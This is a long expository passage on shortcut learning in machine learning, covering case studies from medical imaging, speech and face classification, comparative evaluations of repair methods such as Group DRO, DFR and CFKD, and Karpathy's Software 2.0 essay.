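In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept Indiana's for testing. The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia.

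| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network did significantly worse at the other hospital than at the one where it was trained. Both also scored lower at Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so chance could explain those differences.

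The network trained on both hospitals scored an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test, far above its score at either hospital alone. This was possible because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the negative X-rays came from the NIH. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly with probability 0.92 × 0.80, or 0.736. It ranks 0.016 of the pairs wrongly and ties on the other 0.248. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

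A network can easily tell where an X-ray came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. The metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right was one clue, but covering it would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

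To test whether a pneumonia network would use this information, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the distribution of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
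| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became a better predictor of the disease, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to make their predictions. The harm at Indiana is less certain, because the 95% interval for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with the interval for the lowest-scoring one (0.552 to 0.730). With the natural disease rates, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score at Indiana, so the benefit of the extra data may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut.

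A model can still rely on shortcuts when it is used only at the hospital where it was trained. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from a ward or the emergency department in all 6,254 test cases. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could also use the department to predict pneumonia. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

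### COVID-19 and where the pictures came from

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, while the negative ones came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

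The researchers describe this as close to worst-case confounding. The cow-and-camel collection contained 50 exceptions that could push a network away from the grass rule, but this one had none. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that techniques for weakening such associations do not work when the association is perfect.

The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the first dataset also did badly, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and they covered different periods.

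DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better. Some Spanish patients who had tested positive in a laboratory might have had no visible signs in their lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then edited the X-rays to test cues that heatmaps had highlighted. Swapping the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive one and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from individual X-rays and may not be typical, but they show that medically irrelevant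 details could strongly influence the prediction.

DeGrave thought that doctors rarely or never used such models on patients, partly because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. Few developers had looked for the problem. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* found that 7 of 23 studies of COVID-19 imaging included external validation, but only 1 of the 11 that used chest X-rays did.

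How people assemble a collection affects which cues it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness, and checked whether their output separated positive X-rays from negative ones. Sharpness and contrast separated them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had put together, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other cues.

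Training on a broad range of medical images does not reliably prevent shortcut learning either, as the false alarms from the COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP showed. General models that answer questions about scans are hard to evaluate because they often pass benchmarks without being given the image.

### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

The Pitt corpus is a widely used collection of recordings in which people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers describe a picture of a kitchen scene. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), Liu, Feng and colleagues trained a speech network to tell the two groups apart. They also trained it on the silences alone, and repeated the experiments with Mandarin recordings of the same task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

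| Recordings | Everything | Participant's speech | Silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, noise removed | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |
| Mandarin, noise removed | 80.7 | 74.8 | 58.8 |

Silence could be a legitimate sign if patients pause for longer. But the researchers joined all the silent stretches of a recording together and used only the first 35 seconds, so the input contained little information about the length of pauses. The network must have relied mostly on background sound. In another test, a network trained only on the participants' speech was tested only on the interviewer's speech, and it still identified the participant's group 83.1% of the time. The figure for the Mandarin recordings was 64.1%.

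Removing steady background noise and equalising the volume lowered the score for silences to 63.1%. The researchers used one recording from each of 168 patients and 99 healthy volunteers, so a program that always answered "Alzheimer's" would be right about 63% of the time. The network apparently learned nothing useful from the cleaned silences. The same cleaning barely changed the Mandarin results, so it probably removed little real evidence of the disease.

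Liu and colleagues blame the recording environment but do not explain why it differed between patients and volunteers. They count 543 papers that cite the corpus. One earlier system reached 94.2% on the original recordings, and background noise may account for part of that score.

### Hidden stratification

A model can fail on a group of patients that nobody has labelled separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a good average result can hide poor results on a rare and dangerous kind.

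Their main example is pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, in the NIH X-rays. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing a standard network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for untreated cases without one, where a missed diagnosis can be fatal. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found and treated the condition.

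*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports that scores fell on two X-ray collections when the researchers left out pictures with drains. Neither comparison proves that the drain caused the whole difference. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that cases with drains were also more numerous and more accurately labeled, either of which could raise the score.

Networks do worse on some hidden groups because those cases are harder. A network for detecting hip fractures, with an AUC of 0.994, found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Faint cracks are difficult to see, which is enough to explain the gap without a shortcut.

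Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups:

- In schema completion, experts list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test data. This misses any subtype that the experts leave out.
- In error auditing, a person looks for patterns in the wrong answers, as the radiologist did with the drains. Rare subtypes may produce too few errors to notice.
- Algorithmic measurement groups cases by their representation inside the network and looks for groups with many errors. On the pneumothorax cases, 84% of the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% of the high-error group. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method separated the known subtypes poorly.

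*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that hospital records often do not contain the groups that matter for worst-group accuracy. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a problem with the algorithmic approach too. Training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to the task, such as differences in how a machine acquires the image. If that variation causes errors, it may be hard to find in the network's own features.

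### Face classifiers and the average face

Commercial systems can also be accurate on average but perform very poorly for one group. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classify faces as male or female. Existing test collections contained few women with darker skin, so they assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist determined the skin types. The table gives the percentage of each group that the products misclassified.

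| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A less balanced test would have made the products look better. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's product had kept its error rate within each group, its overall error on IJB-A would have been about 5%, compared with 12.1% on the more balanced test.

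The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of consistently good quality and included people with lighter and darker skin. The three products still misclassified 23.8% to 36.0% of darker-skinned women there, but at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men.

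This makes image quality an unlikely explanation, but it does not establish what the products relied on. The companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data. The products could have learned an unintended cue or been trained on too few examples of some faces. The figures describe only the versions on sale in April and May 2017.

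### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, an Amazon team began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars based on their CVs (Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters, 2018). The software learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men (*Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, Recruiter, 2018). By 2015, the company knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges (Goodman, *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*).

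Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral. It abandoned the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule out that the software would find other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) adds that the technology was returning results almost at random. These accounts all draw on the Reuters report, which relied on five people familiar with the project, so the evidence is testimony, not a measured error rate.

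A mostly male applicant pool does not by itself make sex a useful predictor of who gets hired. If 800 men and 200 women apply and a company hires 10% of each, it hires 80 men and 20 women, but knowing an applicant's sex does not help predict whether they will be hired. Sex becomes a useful predictor if the company has hired women at a lower rate, or if the software gives higher scores to applicants whose CVs resemble those it was trained on. Goodman describes the second mechanism, which virtually guarantees that the software will reproduce the existing workforce.

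Whether the word "women's" was a spurious cue depends on what the labels recorded. It was spurious if they recorded how well people did the job and sex made no difference to that. If they recorded the choices of recruiters who favoured men, the tool was copying those choices. Suppose recruiters hired 20% of qualified men and 10% of equally qualified women. A model that learned this pattern would correctly predict the same recruiters' later choices. It would also pass external validation at another company whose recruiters had the same bias.

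Developers can deal with an unintended cue by removing it or by collecting data in which it no longer predicts the label. For COVID-19, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital supply both positive and negative X-rays, as Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports. These remedies work less well if the labels themselves are biased, as past hiring decisions can be. More records of biased decisions would only teach a model the same bias more accurately. Deleting one word would not help much either, because hobbies and colleges also indicate an applicant's sex and would still help predict the recruiters' choices. Developers would have to train the model to predict something else, perhaps later job performance, though managers' ratings of performance can be biased too. Amazon's first repair addressed only particular words,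 and the company worried that the model might discriminate in other ways. That worry makes sense if the labels were biased, but the reports do not establish whether they were.

### Why a gap seldom identifies its cause

A network that looked only at the lungs might still have scored differently at Mount Sinai and Indiana, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and diagnostic habits. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because a Mount Sinai X-ray was labeled as showing pneumonia even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

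Scores can fall even when the institution stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on a second set of patients from the institution that had supplied its training data, and its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The second set extended almost a year later than the first, but the drop alone cannot show whether changes over time caused it.

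A shortcut can also work as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones, leaving no gap in performance. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at both. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both, a network can use sex as a cue and keep its score. Similarly, hospitals everywhere use chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a network that detects the drain instead of the collapse could pass external validation at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

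Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing the training while keeping the external test the same. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) trained a pneumonia network to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered from the patient's front or back. The network then did better on data from outside hospitals than one trained in the ordinary way. This suggests that the beam's direction had caused some of the errors, although the extra constraint may also have discouraged the use of other cues.

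The field studies show that these failures can be large in real data and can affect the people for whom an error matters most. But the studies only measured errors on collected images and recordings. They did not follow patients to find out whether missing a collapsed lung changed their treatment.

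## Comparative studies of repair

If a network misclassifies cows on beaches because it relies on grass, removing that reliance should correct its answers. A repair can therefore test the diagnosis, but the strength of the test depends on what the repair changes. Suppressing only the network's information about grass gives fairly specific evidence. Extra training on pictures of cows on beaches gives less specific evidence, because it might also teach the network to handle glare. A failed repair is weak evidence against the diagnosis, since the method may not have removed the reliance on grass.

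### What each method changes

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which rare groups contribute little. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sorts the examples into groups by label and cue, and minimises the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $n_g$ for the number of examples in group $g$. Suppose the grass rule has a loss of 0.05 on each of the 950 ordinary pictures of cows and camels and 3.05 on each of the 50 exceptions, for an average loss of 0.20. A rule based on the animal's body has a loss of 0.30 on every picture, so its average loss is higher but its loss on the worst group is much lower (0.30 compared with 3.05). Ordinary training would therefore select the grass rule, while Group DRO would select the body rule.

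Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the exceptions, because the training loss of every group then falls close to zero. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that the method failed for this reason unless they also used a strong penalty on large weights or stopped training early. With those changes, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

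Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the trained network and retrains only its last layer on data with equal-sized groups. It assumes that the network already detects the cow's body but gives grass too much weight. Tsoy and Konstantinov's measurements on birds support this, since most of the forgetting occurred in the last layer.

Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Those examples should mostly be exceptions to the shortcut, such as cows on sand. The first model has to be fairly weak, because a model that had memorised its training data would make no errors on it.

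Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and tries to learn features for which the same final classifier works best in all of them. In the earlier example, background and animal agreed 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in three environments. A classifier that used only the background, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, would need a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to get its probabilities right, where $p$ is the rate of agreement. IRM penalises the use of the background because this weight differs between the environments, at 2.9, 3.5 and 4.6.

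Class artifact compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, works on the network's internal state. It starts from a concept vector $v$ of length 1, which gives the cue's direction in that state. One variant, P-ClArC, replaces each internal state $h$ with

$$h'=h-(v^\top h)\,v+(v^\top z)\,v,$$

where $z$ is the average state for examples without the cue. If the first number in the state measures grass, with $h=(5,2)$ and $z=(1,3)$, the result is $h'=(1,2)$. The grass value drops to its usual level for pictures without grass, and the other number stays the same. If the direction $v$ also contains information about the cow, the method damages that too. Another variant, A-ClArC, adds the cue to examples of every class and continues training. The later RR-ClArC adds a penalty to the loss if the network's output is sensitive to movement along $v$.

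Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new training pictures. An image generator alters each picture until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher, normally a human expert, checks whether the object itself has changed. If only the cue has changed, the new picture keeps its old label and joins the training set. This adds examples to the rare groups. For example, changing the background of a cow picture from a meadow to a beach adds a picture of a cow on a beach, still labelled "cow".

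| Method | What it changes | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | the loss that training minimises | the group of every training and validation example |
| DFR | the last layer | groups for a balanced set and for validation |
| JTT | the weight of each training example | groups for a small validation set |
| IRM | the features the network learns | the environment each example comes from |
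| ClArC | the internal state, or the network's sensitivity to part of it | cue labels for a representative set of examples |
| CFKD | the training pictures | a teacher's verdict on each altered picture |

Repair requires some information from outside the training data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) points out that two different causal processes can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

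### Small collections with a strong cue

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared five of these repairs in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used small image collections with very few exceptions, because medical data is often like that:

- Squares are synthetic pictures that the network classifies by the brightness of a small square. The cue is the brightness of the background.
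- Smiling uses celebrity portraits, and the cue is how opaque a watermark is.
- Blond uses the same portraits to classify hair colour, with gender as the cue.
- Camelyon17 shows tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles shows ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the cue is their size.

The first four collections each came in two versions, with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class 98% of the time, which left two minority groups with 8 training and 2 validation pictures each. In the asymmetric version, the cue was uninformative within one class and nearly constant in the other, which left one such group. Follicles kept its natural link between size and stage, and its smallest group had 93 training pictures.

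For each collection, the researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and applied every repair to it. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test pictures, in per cent. All methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Collection | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
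| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
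| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistent method. They ranked the methods mainly by average accuracy over the four groups. By that measure, CFKD came first in six of the nine collections and second in two. Its lead in worst-group accuracy is narrower, as it came first in four collections and RR-ClArC in three, and their means differ by three points.

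On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers could not determine why, because only an expert can judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic. Group DRO raised the same network's worst-group accuracy to 75.6%, so the failure could be repaired.

Bender helped to develop CFKD, and both researchers co-wrote *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), which argues for it. Their comparison also gave CFKD some advantages. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have, and it judged four altered versions of each picture. CFKD needs no group labels, but it could still require a lot of human work, since an expert acting as the teacher would have to make about 4,000 judgements to repair a network trained on one of the 1,000-picture collections.

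DFR was at a disadvantage because it reused 32 training pictures, eight per group, whereas its developers recommend balanced data that the network has not seen. Most of the networks already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method on Follicles, where it had 372 pictures and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it normally trains a network from the start but was used here to correct a finished one.

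### Group labels from SpRAy

Few real datasets label the shortcut cue, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters similar heatmaps. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, mostly by outlining the clusters by hand. The table shows worst-group accuracy with the true labels and with SpRAy's.

| Collection | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
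|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8 → 5.0 | 50.3 → 49.0 | 37.3 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0 → 45.2 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 63.0 → 32.2 | 81.0 → 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1 → 18.8 | 4.8 → 40.8 | 27.6 → 34.6 | 32.6 → 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5 → 57.5 | 75.6 → 38.6 | 65.3 → 32.2 | 54.9 → 34.7 |
| Follicles | 70.8 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 59.3 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 45.8 |

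Fourteen of the 20 scores fell. SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares but much worse for subtler cues. On Smiling, it put 30 pictures into a minority group that really had 10, and only 6 of the 30 had the right cue label. On Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, but an engineer who did not might have accepted those clusters.

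### Why scarce exceptions make tuning unreliable

Label quality cannot explain some of these changes. Group DRO improved from 4.8% to 40.8% on Smiling with much worse labels, while P-ClArC lost half its accuracy on asymmetric Squares with almost perfect labels. Delzer and Bender mainly blame model selection. For some methods, they tried many settings and kept the version with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures, which included only two from each minority group.

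With two pictures, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A version that is right on 30% of the whole group has a 9% chance of getting both pictures right. If a search tries 50 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is $1-0.91^{50}$, or 99%. A much better version, right 80% of the time, gets a perfect score only 64% of the time, so the search can easily choose a bad version over a good one. Versions that start from the same network are not independent, so the chance that a bad one gets a perfect score is lower than 99%.

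In the study, for example, P-ClArC did best on asymmetric Blond's validation pictures when applied after the first layer, but best on the test pictures when applied after the sixth. On Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of the 20 highest-ranked versions of RR-ClArC would have done about as well on the test as the best version with true labels, but it was not selected. Group DRO and DFR had fewer settings to search, so lucky results were less likely to affect them. CFKD kept the version for which the teacher most often agreed that an altered picture had changed class, instead of using minority-group accuracy.

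Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that choosing models by their accuracy on the worst class worked surprisingly well without any group labels. That would not help with the symmetric collections here, because a network that relied entirely on the cue would still get about 98% of both classes right.

### Whether repair beats ordinary training

Earlier comparisons often found that specialised methods did no better than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests networks on kinds of data missing from their training. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched the best specialised methods across its seven datasets. On five of these datasets, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reported average accuracies of 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for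 IRM and 60.9% for Group DRO.

These comparisons and Delzer and Bender's measure different things. DomainBed averages accuracy over unfamiliar domains, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs and cartoons. Such domains differ in many ways, so a shortcut may not be the main cause of error. Average accuracy can also hide the failures that repairs are meant to correct. On Waterbirds, a network with ordinary training scored 97.3% on average but 62.6% on the worst group, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

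The studies also define groups differently. In DomainBed, Group DRO treats each training domain as a group, whereas Delzer and Bender defined groups by label and cue. If cows stand on grass in every training domain, a model that uses grass to identify cows does well even in its worst domain, so Group DRO does not discourage this shortcut. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), one test reversed a cue that had agreed with the label in both training environments. Ordinary training scored 21.1%, Group DRO 21.2% and IRM 21.5%. IRM did hardly any better than the other two, even though the cue's strength differed between the training environments, which should have given it an advantage. The paper's own method scored 59.9%, so much better results were possible.

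Delzer and Bender also used a weaker baseline. They chose the unrepaired network by ordinary validation accuracy but most of the repaired ones by average group accuracy, and the repairs involved further training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better selection or longer training. An unrepaired network chosen by average group accuracy and trained for equally long would show how much.

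Larger comparisons suggest that repair helps in some cases. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, and found that the methods helped with some kinds of shift but not others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) excluded some benchmarks as invalid. On the rest, Group DRO had consistently high worst-group accuracy, but so did the simpler methods of reweighting or resampling the groups. An engineer who knows the misleading cue and has enough labelled exceptions to it can therefore expect repair to help, and may not need a complicated method.

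### A recent result on text

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, tested repairs on BERT and proposed one of their own, InterpoLL. A small auxiliary model first identifies likely exceptions, namely the training examples it gets wrong. For each ordinary example, InterpoLL then mixes in some of the internal representation of an exception with the same label:

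$$z_i'=(1-\lambda)z_i+\lambda z_j,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 0.5.$$

The mixture weakens the link between the shortcut and the label without changing the right answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on MultiNLI, FDCL18 (a text-classification collection) and Amazon reviews. The last column gives accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

| Method | MultiNLI, i.i.d. | MultiNLI, o.o.d. | FDCL18, average | FDCL18, minority | Amazon |
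|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 81.3 | 35.6 | 53.8 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 57.3 | 53.3 |
| JTT | 84.1 | 71.8 | 76.1 | 55.6 | 52.9 |
| DFR | 84.4 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 78.8 | 61.2 | 55.2 |

On MultiNLI, where researchers had already identified the shortcuts, every repair gained at least nine points on the o.o.d. test and lost less than one on the i.i.d. test. On FDCL18, Group DRO gained 22 points on minority examples but lost five overall, so the better choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. On the Amazon reviews, where the groups are individual reviewers and aren't defined by any particular shortcut, none of the three older methods beat ordinary training.

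InterpoLL did best on all three out-of-distribution or minority measures, but its developers ran the comparison. They also report gains for larger models, including one with 3 billion weights, whose accuracy on HANS rose from 78.9% to 84.5%. All of these models were trained for a specific classification task, so the results do not show that such a repair would make a chat assistant notice that a couch is too heavy to carry.

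### Removing one shortcut of several

Removing one shortcut can make a network fail on pictures it used to get right. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, and Alavi explains it with a simple linear model. The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the right label, subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one, and answers correctly if the total is above zero. In one version, a feature that is right with probability $p$ has strength $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

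Suppose the animal's body has strength 2, the background 1.5 and a watermark 3, so they indicate the right label about 88%, 82% and 95% of the time, respectively. The table shows the total for pictures where the body indicates the right label.

| Picture | No repair | Background removed | Watermark removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
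| Only the watermark misleads | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Both cues mislead | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Before the repair, the model fails only when the background and the watermark both mislead. Removing its reliance on the background makes it also fail when only the watermark misleads. Its reliance on the watermark has not grown, but the body and background together had outweighed the watermark, and the body alone does not. Removing its reliance on the watermark instead corrects every group, because the body outweighs the background.

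Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls in this model as more shortcuts are removed, though accuracy can fall for particular groups. An engineer who checks only one group may therefore reject a useful repair or miss the harm it does to other groups. The proof assumes that the cues are independent given the label and that training removes the chosen cue completely. In simulations where only half the training examples were edited, 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep networks trained on synthetic and real images showed the predicted pattern of gains and losses.

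Repairs that train on altered pictures can also introduce label errors, because an alteration may change the object while the picture keeps its old label. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single such error among 1,000 otherwise noiseless examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. A penalty on large weights made the model more tolerant of errors, but a human teacher in CFKD would still have to be careful about which pictures to accept.

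Having several cues also makes balanced groups harder to assemble. With two classes and three cues that are each present or absent, there are 16 groups, and some may have no pictures. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* presents this as a weakness of DFR and claims that CFKD handles several cues without difficulty, because it can alter a different feature in each new picture. Delzer and Bender designated and measured only one cue per collection, so their comparison does not test that claim.

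## Engineering studies: what testing can establish about a learned component

Every repair in those comparisons started from a cue that somebody had already identified. Engineers deciding whether to put a learned component into a product rarely have a list of its shortcuts, so they have to judge it mostly by tests. The limits of those tests matter for a 2017 proposal that trained networks should take over much of the work of hand-written code.

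### The Software 2.0 argument

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, proposed replacing some hand-written software with neural networks in the essay *Software 2.0* (2017). In Software 1.0, a programmer writes explicit instructions. In Software 2.0, people supply a goal, such as matching a set of labelled examples, and a network design that serves as a rough skeleton of the program. Training then searches for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy compares the dataset to source code and training to a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. He argues that for many real problems, collecting data is much easier than writing the program. He expects networks to take over wherever the algorithm is hard to design and repeated evaluation is possible and takes few resources.

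He lists several advantages:

- A network consists mostly of two operations, multiplying matrices and setting negative numbers to zero. This makes it easy to build into chips and to move between machines.
- Each run takes the same time and memory, so the program cannot get stuck in an endless loop.
- Engineers can double a network's speed, at some cost in accuracy, by removing half of its channels and retraining it.
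- Two networks that were trained separately can be trained further as one, so that each adapts to the other.
- For images, sound and speech, among other areas, a network is better than any code a person could write.

Most of these advantages concern how the program runs, so a network that recognises cows by the grass shares these advantages. The constant running time applies only to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes one pass for each word or part of a word, so a longer answer takes more time.

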